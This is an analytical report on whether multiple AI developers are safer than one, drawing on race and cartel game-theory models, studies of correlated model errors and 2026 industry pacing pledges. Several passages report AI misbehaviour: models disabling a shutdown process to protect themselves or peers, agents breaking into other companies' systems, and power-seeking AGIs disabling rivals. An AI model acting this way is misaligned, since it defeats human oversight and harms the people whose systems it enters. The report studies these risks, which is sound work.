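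Some people who favor several projects think only a very small share of them need to be safe. One responsible company could find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or publish convincing evidence that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. If one safe project is enough, five independent projects with a 40 percent chance of success each would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one. But sharing a solution may mean giving trade secrets to competitors, and evidence of danger helps only if the other companies or their governments act on it. Even some who make this argument expect it to fail once AI can design weapons that threaten everyone.

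The number of draws may also be much larger than the number of leading developers. *agi in a vulnerable world* describes a future where computing power becomes so cheap that many people can build AGI, and where unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI. Fifty projects that are each safe with probability 0.99 have only about a 60 percent chance of all being safe. Theft adds more draws. If thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing the model when there is one project, and a 33 percent chance against each project when there are three, they get at least one of the three models about 70 percent of the time.

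In the Sacks-Amodei dispute, Sacks wants to keep the number of companies up, while Amodei's tests aim to make each one safer. In this example, if every system has to be safe, raising each of five projects' chance of being safe from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the chance of a good outcome from 0.59 to 0.77. Cutting the five projects to three, with each still at 0.90, lifts it to 0.73.

### When developers make the same mistakes

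The example assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent, but real developers train similar kinds of models on much the same text, hire each other's researchers and read each other's papers. Suppose that half of the time the projects all have the same outcome, and the other half their outcomes are independent. With five projects that are each safe with probability 0.9, the chance that every system is safe rises from 0.59 to 0.75, and the chance of a safe majority falls from 0.99 to 0.95. If the projects always have the same outcome, both chances are 0.90, the same as for one project.

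Shared methods therefore weaken both the urn objection and the case for many developers. They also set a minimum risk. In the half-shared case, there is a 5 percent chance that all the projects fail at once, and adding more projects cannot reduce it.

Some evidence suggests that the failures of different AI models overlap substantially. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how alike two models were with a compression program, since similar texts shrink more when compressed together. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is what chance predicts and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, about half as much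 but still more than chance would produce.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures overstate how similar the models' flaws are, because an unpredictable event surprises every forecaster in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if caution were their only shared flaw.

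The trend in how similar models' mistakes are may matter more than how similar they are now. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among larger models and among models from the same company. If both patterns continue, the benefit of having several designs will shrink as AI becomes more powerful.

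All of these studies measure wrong answers to questions with known answers. Such errors are only indirect evidence about whether two models would also share a hidden goal of escaping control.

### How many AIs would survive

Some philosophers ask how many AGIs there would eventually be if AGIs sought power for goals of their own. They call this the polarity problem. The first such AGI would have a reason to disable any that came later, before they could interfere with its plans, and later ones would have a reason to defend themselves.

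The simplest model uses three lengths of time: how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defense takes, and how far the second AGI lags behind the first. The first AGI wins if the attack time is shorter than the lag and the defense time combined. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defense 20. If the second AGI arrives 60 days after the first, its defense would not be ready until day 80, so the first disables it. If it arrives 5 days after the first, its defense is ready on day 25 and it survives. If defense takes 40 days, the second loses even when the two arrive together. The time each needs to become powerful does not affect the outcome as long as it is the same for both.

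Several developers of similar ability would shorten the lag between the first AGI and its rivals, so more AGIs would probably survive. They would also make attacking less attractive to the first AGI. An AGI that beats each rival 80 percent of the time has only a 41 percent chance of beating four in a row, and it may not know whether it is the first. The model still predicts that an AGI will usually attack unless it would lose a lot by failing, so people who want several AGIs to survive would make failed attacks more damaging to the attacker, strengthen defenses and keep each AGI unsure of its rivals' abilities.

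The philosophers who set up the problem tentatively think several AGIs would be safer for people than one. If each AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human goals, there is a 90 percent chance of disaster when a single AGI controls everything. With ten AGIs, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one shares human goals, and people might form coalitions with it, as small states do. But several AGIs are safer only if a minority of them can protect people. If a majority has to share human goals, a single AGI is safer, because the chance of a friendly majority among five is under 1 percent. Several AGIs might also fight long wars with human casualties.

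Even if several AGIs are safer than one, it does not follow that several developers are safer than one. More developers make it harder for everyone to agree never to build power-seeking AGI, and harder to find and switch off one that somebody has built.

The number of AI systems and the number of developers can also vary separately. One company can run thousands of copies of a model, all of which share any flaw from its training. A single international project could instead train several different AGIs on purpose, which would spread the risk across designs without adding competitors, though nobody outside the project could check its leaders. Five companies using the same methods could produce systems so similar that, for safety purposes, they count as one design. The urn argument concerns separate attempts that might fail, while arguments about power concentration concern the people in charge.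 Anyone who claims that "several" is safer therefore has to specify whether they are counting systems or developers.

### Attack and defense

The share of AI systems that must be safe depends on whether AI makes it easier to attack or to defend. If one hostile system can do irreparable damage before others respond, every system has to be safe. If defenders can detect and stop it, a safe majority or even a safe minority may be enough.

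Computer security gives the best evidence so far, and it is mixed. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to fix all of them. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by an American defense research agency in which one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent. If a program had ten flaws and each had a 61 percent chance of being patched, all ten would be patched less than 1 percent of the time. But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. If an attack took ten steps and defenders had a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, it would go unnoticed 11 percent of the time.

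Researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that it currently does, because attackers can fail many times with little consequence and need only a few successes. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in hacking contests. When defenders had to keep their services running, as real companies do, it found no statistically significant difference between the two sides. This does not prove that there is no difference, and the contests leave out the months that a hospital may take to install a patch.

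More capable AI could move the balance toward defense, at least in software. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the defender has found the same flaw as the attacker and can fix it. If both sides find all ten and the defender patches them first, the attacker has none left to use. Defense is harder in biology, because protecting people against a pathogen takes longer than patching a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

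Better evidence would come from contests in which one hostile AI faces several defenders that share what they learn, since safe AIs would be in that situation if they were the majority. Researchers would also need to know how long real organizations take to repair flaws and to produce vaccines or treatments, compared with how long an attacker needs. An AI with a three-month head start would do little to protect people if those repairs or treatments took three years.

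The defenders also have to be willing to act against other AIs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, from both American and Chinese developers, sometimes acted to protect itself or another AI, for instance by disabling a shutdown process. Some of the surest defenses, such as controlling who may use large numbers of AI chips, also require an authority that can stop any developer. A world with several developers might then be safe only if one body held much of the power that Sacks wants to keep divided.

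Even if defenders have the advantage, competition may change how careful each project is. If it is enough for a majority of projects to be safe, five projects are safer than a single project with a 0.90 chance of being safe only if each of the five still has more than about a 0.75 chance of being safe.

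## How the number of competitors changes spending on safety

Outsiders see little of how AI companies divide their resources between speed and safety, so it is hard to tell whether five competing projects would each keep a 0.75 chance of being safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals, and finds limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Most researchers have therefore used game theory to study the question, and in 2026 a few ran experiments in which people or language models played a simplified race.

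### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the model that many later ones extend. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first released it as a report, and a journal published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing to each other, from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

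In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. The expected harm from a cut therefore falls as the number of teams grows, and each team settles on a safety level of μ/(en) or 1, whichever is lower. If μ and e are both 1, each of two teams chooses 0.5 and each of five chooses 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

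Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

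When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as the most capable team gains from its skill. Raising μ to 5 makes skill matter five times as much, so teams have less reason to cut corners.

Of the cases compared, five teams are safer than two only where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues do not think this exception justifies splitting teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other. They would rather encourage teams to merge. The exception also fits today's companies poorly, because they release models that anyone can test, although they keep their strongest ones to themselves for a while.

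When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this case, extra teams reduce safety only by shrinking the expected lead, which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. If the lead stays the same, adding teams doesn't change the leader's safety level.

Barnett wants the United States and China to tell each other what their unreleased models can do. This corresponds to moving from the second row of the table to the third, which makes the race safer when μ is 1 and more dangerous when μ is 5. Disclosure without an agreement to slow down could therefore help or hurt, depending on how much a developer gains by skimping on safety.

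The model assumes that only the winner's AI matters, so its results cover only the effects of haste and leave out the danger that each extra project adds by building its own system.

### How much the winner keeps, and how soon

How hard teams race depends on more than their number. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same model by having every firm agree in advance to give away a fixed share of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad for a firm, so enmity falls.

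Five teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 1, face a 67 percent chance of disaster. That chance falls to about 35 percent if the teams promise that the winner will give away three-quarters of its profits, and if they consider a rival giving the money away 40 percent as bad as a disaster, compared with 50 percent for a rival keeping it. Two teams without the promise face a 42 percent chance, so sharing the prize can reduce the risk more than removing three competitors, if firms keep their word. Bova and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty, because a firm that had won everything might be powerful enough to break its promise.

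The distance to the prize also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which developers earn a little each round and a large prize at the finish, and copy whichever strategy earns the most. Careless developers move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. They usually take over when the finish is near, but careful developers do well when it is far away, because ordinary income then matters more than the prize.

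In the near case with two developers, if the risk of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off being careful. Han and his co-authors report that their results also hold for larger races. By the same comparison, the upper limit is about 88 percent for three developers and 94 percent for five, so adding competitors widens the range in which private and common interests conflict.

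### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that each split a limited budget between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who tested Deutsch and Singer's argument in 1975, is a different scholar.) In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

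They also find that a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, a firm expects to lose but races anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gets 100 if there is no catastrophe, and there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 60. With n equal firms, each firm's expected payoff is 70/n − 18. That is 17 with two firms and about 5 with three, but −0.5 with four and −4 with five. A firm that quits the five-firm race still faces the same risk because the others carry on, so its expected payoff would be −18 and it does better to stay in. In the model itself, the danger also grows with the number of firms, which makes the critical number smaller.

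Tan's two-state model has the same logic, which Tan argues holds for any number of players. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this logic may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. They may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would let each of them slow down without falling behind.

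The most surprising result is that giving every firm more chips or money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but makes it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more.

The example helps explain why. Winning immediately is worth 52 to a firm (70 minus 18). If it does not win immediately, it can still expect the average payoff from the race, which counts for less the longer the firm has to wait. Suppose waiting halves this payoff when resources are scarce but reduces it by only a fifth when they are plentiful, because AGI then arrives sooner. With two firms, more resources raise the payoff from waiting from 8.5 to 13.6, so a firm gains less by sprinting and can put more into safety. With five firms, the payoff falls from −2 to −3.2, so a firm gains more by sprinting and puts more of the new resources into speed.

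If this is right, a limit on chips could make an industry of two or three firms less safe and an industry of ten firms safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also supports the case for a cautious public project, which would add a competitor but encourage the private firms to be more careful. So even in this model, the effect of an extra developer depends on its goals.

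The assumption of a fixed pool is questionable because a new company often brings new investors and buys chips that nobody else would have bought. In the short run, though, chip factories can make only a limited number.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes instead that each new lab brings its own computing power. Gan follows the labs through a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers.

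The key quantity in the model is the value of a month, V, which is how much the cumulative hazard (the sum of all the monthly risks) falls if the takeoff period lasts one month longer. It falls mainly because safety researchers have more time to learn. If V is 8 percent, the extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.08.

Suppose one rule sets the speed of all N labs. A month of delay then lowers the danger by the full V. It costs the labs only r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, because one of them still wins the prize. The labs should keep slowing down as long as V is greater than r.

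A lab acting alone faces a different trade. Its own delay removes only its own share of the danger, V/N. It loses r and also some of its chance of winning the prize. That second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The factor (N − 1)/N is there because a lab that gets ahead takes its extra chance from the other N − 1 labs. So a lab accepts the month only if:

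V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 7.5 percent, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three labs, π is one half and the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 labs | 3 labs under a common rule |
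|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle, per month | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 0.25% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period, in months | 28 | 18 | 15 | 69 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% | 6% |

The share of computing power spent on research swings from 11 to 95 percent, but the length of the takeoff period changes much less, because research in this model has diminishing returns. Quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the pace. Five labs would behave like four, because four already spend 95 percent on research, which is all that is left after safety.

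These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend 50 percent on research. The three-lab column is therefore assumed, and only the other columns are predictions. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are only 5 to 10 percent.

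Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for three racing labs. A common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The race therefore matters less if AI is less dangerous, but the labs do not become more patient. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, three labs would spend more than half of their computing power on research even if speed did not help them win the prize, because delay would make them so little safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that greater danger makes it easier for two firms to both hold back, as does faster progress in safety research.

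In the 75 percent scenario, removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe to 53 percent. Halving the advantage of a head start instead lowers it to 49 percent. Requiring each lab to spend 25 percent on safety rather than 5 lowers it to 54 percent, and would lower it further if the labs did not respond by racing harder. Removing a lab therefore reduces the risk about as much as either of the other changes, which governments may find easier to make than closing a company.

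The number of labs also affects what happens when one of them slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the ratio of the prize to what each lab keeps no matter who wins. With N labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if this ratio is above N(N − 2), which is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. A lab that slows down a little will therefore always slow a single rival, but it may make three rivals speed up.

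A head start helps a lab most when its chance of winning is near one half. If one of two labs slows down, its rival's chance moves away from one half, so the rival gains less from hurrying. When there are four labs and one slows down, the other three labs' chances move closer to one half, so they gain more from hurrying.

### When each lab adds its own danger

The results above assume that four labs working at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. Gan made this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, but it leaves out the objection that every additional project adds another chance of catastrophe.

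Gan therefore also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed amount of danger. An extra lab no longer reduces the share of its own danger that each lab bears, and the prize becomes a smaller part of what the whole industry stands to gain. With the same inputs, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each lab races a little less hard as the number rises above three.

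Each lab spends the same share on research whether there are two labs or five, because it faces the same hurdle, but five labs together create two and a half times as much danger. If two labs had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five would have about an 82 percent chance. Gan finds that total risk rises with every lab added from one to five. This result comes from calculations, not a general proof, so other inputs might change it.

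### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds that the race would stop, without any limit on the number of labs or their speed, if every lab published each finding about making AI more capable as soon as it had one. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. The part of the hurdle that comes from the prize, κ(N − 1)π, would disappear.

With full publication, each lab would also bear the full consequences of its research. Ordinarily, a lab's research brings only its own arrival forward, and the lab counts only its own share of the extra danger. If labs published everything, each lab's research would bring every lab's arrival forward slightly and add to the danger of the shared frontier in the same proportion. The lab would therefore weigh the whole danger against r, as a common rule would, and the hurdle would fall to V = r. In the 75 percent scenario, three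 labs would cut the average share of computing power they use for research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. If the labs kept their findings secret but speed no longer helped them win the prize, the share would be 0.33 percent.

In practice, publication falls well short of full and immediate sharing. Gan points out that a lab keeps a head start for as long as it delays publishing, that labs can do some research in private, and that foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. A lab that hides a single important finding gains the lead that the others have given up, so somebody would have to check for hidden research. Companies that release open-weight models usually publish the finished model but only part of how they made it.

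Gan also assumes that all labs have the same computing power. A lab with twice as many chips could use the same findings to train a larger model, and the contest would return. This is close to Amodei's objection to open models. Publication would also add draws from the urn if outsiders could afford to use the published methods. Publication is therefore most attractive as long as only a few labs, with similar resources, can afford to train the best models.

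### Races played by people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won a prize but could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

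The size of the risk mattered less than Fernández Domingos and Han expected. Players chose unsafe development equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But if the other player had just made an unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round rose by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should check them. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so the game does not test what people do when a rival's mistake can ruin everyone.

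In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game and a version for three to five companies. In the first five rounds of the two-player game, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Only two small OpenAI models played the baseline races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily as the number of companies grew. The two models differed by at least 60 percentage points in races of every size, far more than either model's rate changed with the number of companies. In the two-player game, telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised unsafe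 choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

This is weak evidence about the number of competitors. Changing the size of the race also changed the payoffs. If all companies play safe, each earns 0.33 a round in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 a round in a race of five. Each combination of model, risk and size had only ten races. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time.

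None of these studies varied the number of human players. The claim that more competitors make developers less careful therefore rests on models and on general evidence that people take more risks when they compete.

### Divided attention among AI developers

Deutsch and Singer's argument about divided attention points the opposite way from most of these models. A navy has to divide its ships among its rivals, as Britain did in 1912 when it moved battleships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea to face Germany, but a lab's lead counts against all its rivals at once. This adds to the pressure. In Gan's main version, (N − 1)π, the part of the hurdle that κ multiplies, rises from 0.6 with two labs to 1.0 with three and about 1.3 with four.

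When developers do respond to particular rivals, they may not give them all equal attention. In Armstrong's model with full information, the leader considers only the second-best team, which is usually closer behind when there are more teams. Britain similarly focused on Germany before 1914.

The version of Gan's model in which each lab adds its own danger is closer to Deutsch and Singer's view, since each lab races a little less hard once there are more than three labs. But the labs slow down because the prize matters less to them, and the total danger still grows as more labs join.

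Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may delay releasing a system to learn from its competitors' experience. They also find that the advantage of being first can make firms release too early, and that this is more likely when their technology is more alike. Since the leading developers use similar methods, they may be more likely to release too early than to delay.

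The human experiment offers some support for Deutsch and Singer's starting point, because players reacted to their rival's last move, but the experiment cannot show whether a player with four rivals would react less to each of them. The larger races between language models don't settle this either, because the models barely reacted to their rivals even in pairs. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of what a statistical model used to predict people's choices, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

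A better test would have people play in groups of two and groups of five with matched payoffs, and count how often they answer one rival's unsafe move with an unsafe move. If people with four rivals responded this way much less often, Deutsch and Singer's argument might apply to AI developers. If one careless player were enough to make the other four play unsafely, having more developers would be more dangerous than the models in this section imply, since most of them assume that every lab is equally careful.

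## Whether fewer developers make an agreement to slow down easier

Developers that push each other to hurry could instead agree to slow down together. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed reduces the danger far more than removing one lab does. But each developer gains by continuing to hurry while the others slow down, so an agreement lasts only if a developer that breaks it loses more than it gains. Cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, face the same problem, and the standard result in economics is that small groups keep such agreements more easily.

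### Why small groups hold together better

Suppose n developers hold back and share a prize worth 1 each period, so each gets 1/n. If one of them cheats by racing ahead, it takes the whole prize for one period. The others then stop cooperating, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. Holding back forever is then worth:

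(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/[n(1 − δ)]

Cheating is worth 1. Restraint therefore pays if 1/[n(1 − δ)] is at least 1, which means:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

In a simple repeated-game model, an agreement holds only if the weight each developer puts on future payoffs, relative to present ones, is at least 0.50 with two developers, 0.67 with three and 0.83 with six. The threshold rises because each extra member shrinks everyone's share, while a developer that cheats still takes the whole prize.

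The weight developers give the future depends on how soon they expect the contest to end, as well as on their patience. If they all think there is a 40 percent chance in each period that somebody will build AGI and end the contest, the weight cannot exceed 0.6. Two developers could then keep the agreement, but three could not.

Cheating is also more tempting when it takes longer to discover. If the others need k months to notice, a cheating developer takes the whole prize for k months, and restraint is the better choice only if δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Suppose δ is 0.95, so that each month counts for 95 percent as much as the month before. Two developers could then keep the agreement if they noticed cheating within 13 months, but six would have to notice within three.

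This all assumes that a developer that cheats eventually loses its gains. If it keeps the prize permanently, cheating is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is n times what holding back is worth. The weight on the future, δ, cancels out, so no amount of patience makes holding back worthwhile, even with two developers. A decisive strategic advantage would be a prize of this kind. If cheating only sometimes brings a permanent win, patient developers can still hold back, but only if the chance of that win is below 1/n.

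| Developers | Smallest weight on the next period | Longest that cheating can go unnoticed, at a monthly weight of 0.95 | Chance of a permanent win must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 13 months | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 7 months | 33% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 3 months | 17% |

Developers rarely have equal shares, and the smallest share matters most to whether an agreement can hold. A developer that gets a share s of the prize needs a weight of at least 1 − s. If two large companies get 45 percent each and a third gets 10 percent, the third needs a weight of 0.90, compared with about 0.83 for each of six equal companies. Removing a competitor therefore helps most if it is the one with the least to lose from a race.

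### When two firms hold back

The sharing game leaves out the possibility of disaster, which even a cheat with a permanent lead has reason to fear. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, adds this possibility to a contest between two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while safety research can handle the more capable firm's AI. Once it can't, there is some risk at every moment of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh call it "pacing" when firms advance only as fast as safety research does.

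If the danger is low, the two firms cannot keep pacing. Either firm can earn the profits of a race by racing, whatever the other does, and those profits are higher than the profits from pacing.

In this model, a race cannot last if the danger is high, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until its rival draws level. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that waits gains no safety because its rival goes ahead.

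Between these levels, racing and pacing can both last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. With one set of numbers that Fudenberg and Koh use, a firm with a small lead gets these payoffs:

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader slows down, and both pace once the rival has caught up | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows down, and both race once the rival has caught up | 0.340 |

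The units are arbitrary, but the leader loses little by slowing down first. On these numbers, it should do so if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival will then do the same. This fits the claim that companies are stuck in a race none of them wants, but it also suggests that a modest change in expectations could end the race.

Developers may not start to slow down if AI is already far ahead of safety research. The leader would be in danger during the long wait for safety research to catch up, and may prefer to keep racing. So even two firms that would keep an agreement made early may be unable to start one late.

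The firms in this model enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the agreement, as in the sharing game. The threat weakens if firms can hide what they have built. Suppose a new AI model becomes visible only when its developer releases it, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival can never close, even after finding out.

With the same numbers, and a danger that stays constant once AI outruns safety research, pacing is worth 0.400 to each of two equal firms. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out at once and 0.417 if it never does. Cheating and pacing are worth the same if the rival takes as long to find out as the profits of two racing firms take to grow by about 84 percent. If those profits doubled every year, that would be about ten and a half months.

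Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside each company and can report on models before their release. Their model has only two firms, so it does not show how the tolerable delay changes with more firms. In the sharing game, the tolerable delay shrinks quickly as the number of developers grows, which makes inspection more valuable.

### What the companies signed in 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the statement is not binding.

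OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter, but support was uneven. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count in which the signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was missing, and one reluctant developer can matter more to an agreement than many supporters at the others.

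In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Fudenberg and Koh also recommend outside evaluators, but evaluators at one company cannot reassure that company about the others.

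According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. The sharing game gives some reason for his suspicion, because a leader with a large share loses least from an agreement that keeps everyone in place. Its willingness to sign is therefore little evidence of whether trailing companies would comply.

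The companies signed only one document together, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

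None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, even though such a limit is the measure that helps most in Gan's model, and each company's auditors report to its own board rather than to its rivals. Six companies signed the agreement, but none of them conceded anything to the others, so it is weak evidence about whether six could agree to slow down.

The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu adds that *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into other companies' systems. The kind of internal controls the accord asks for depend on executives acting on such warnings.

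By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. Such a law would make the number of American companies matter much less, because the government would punish cheating and nobody would have to rely on the threat of a renewed race to deter it.

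### Agreeing on what to measure

OpenAI made the most specific proposal. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

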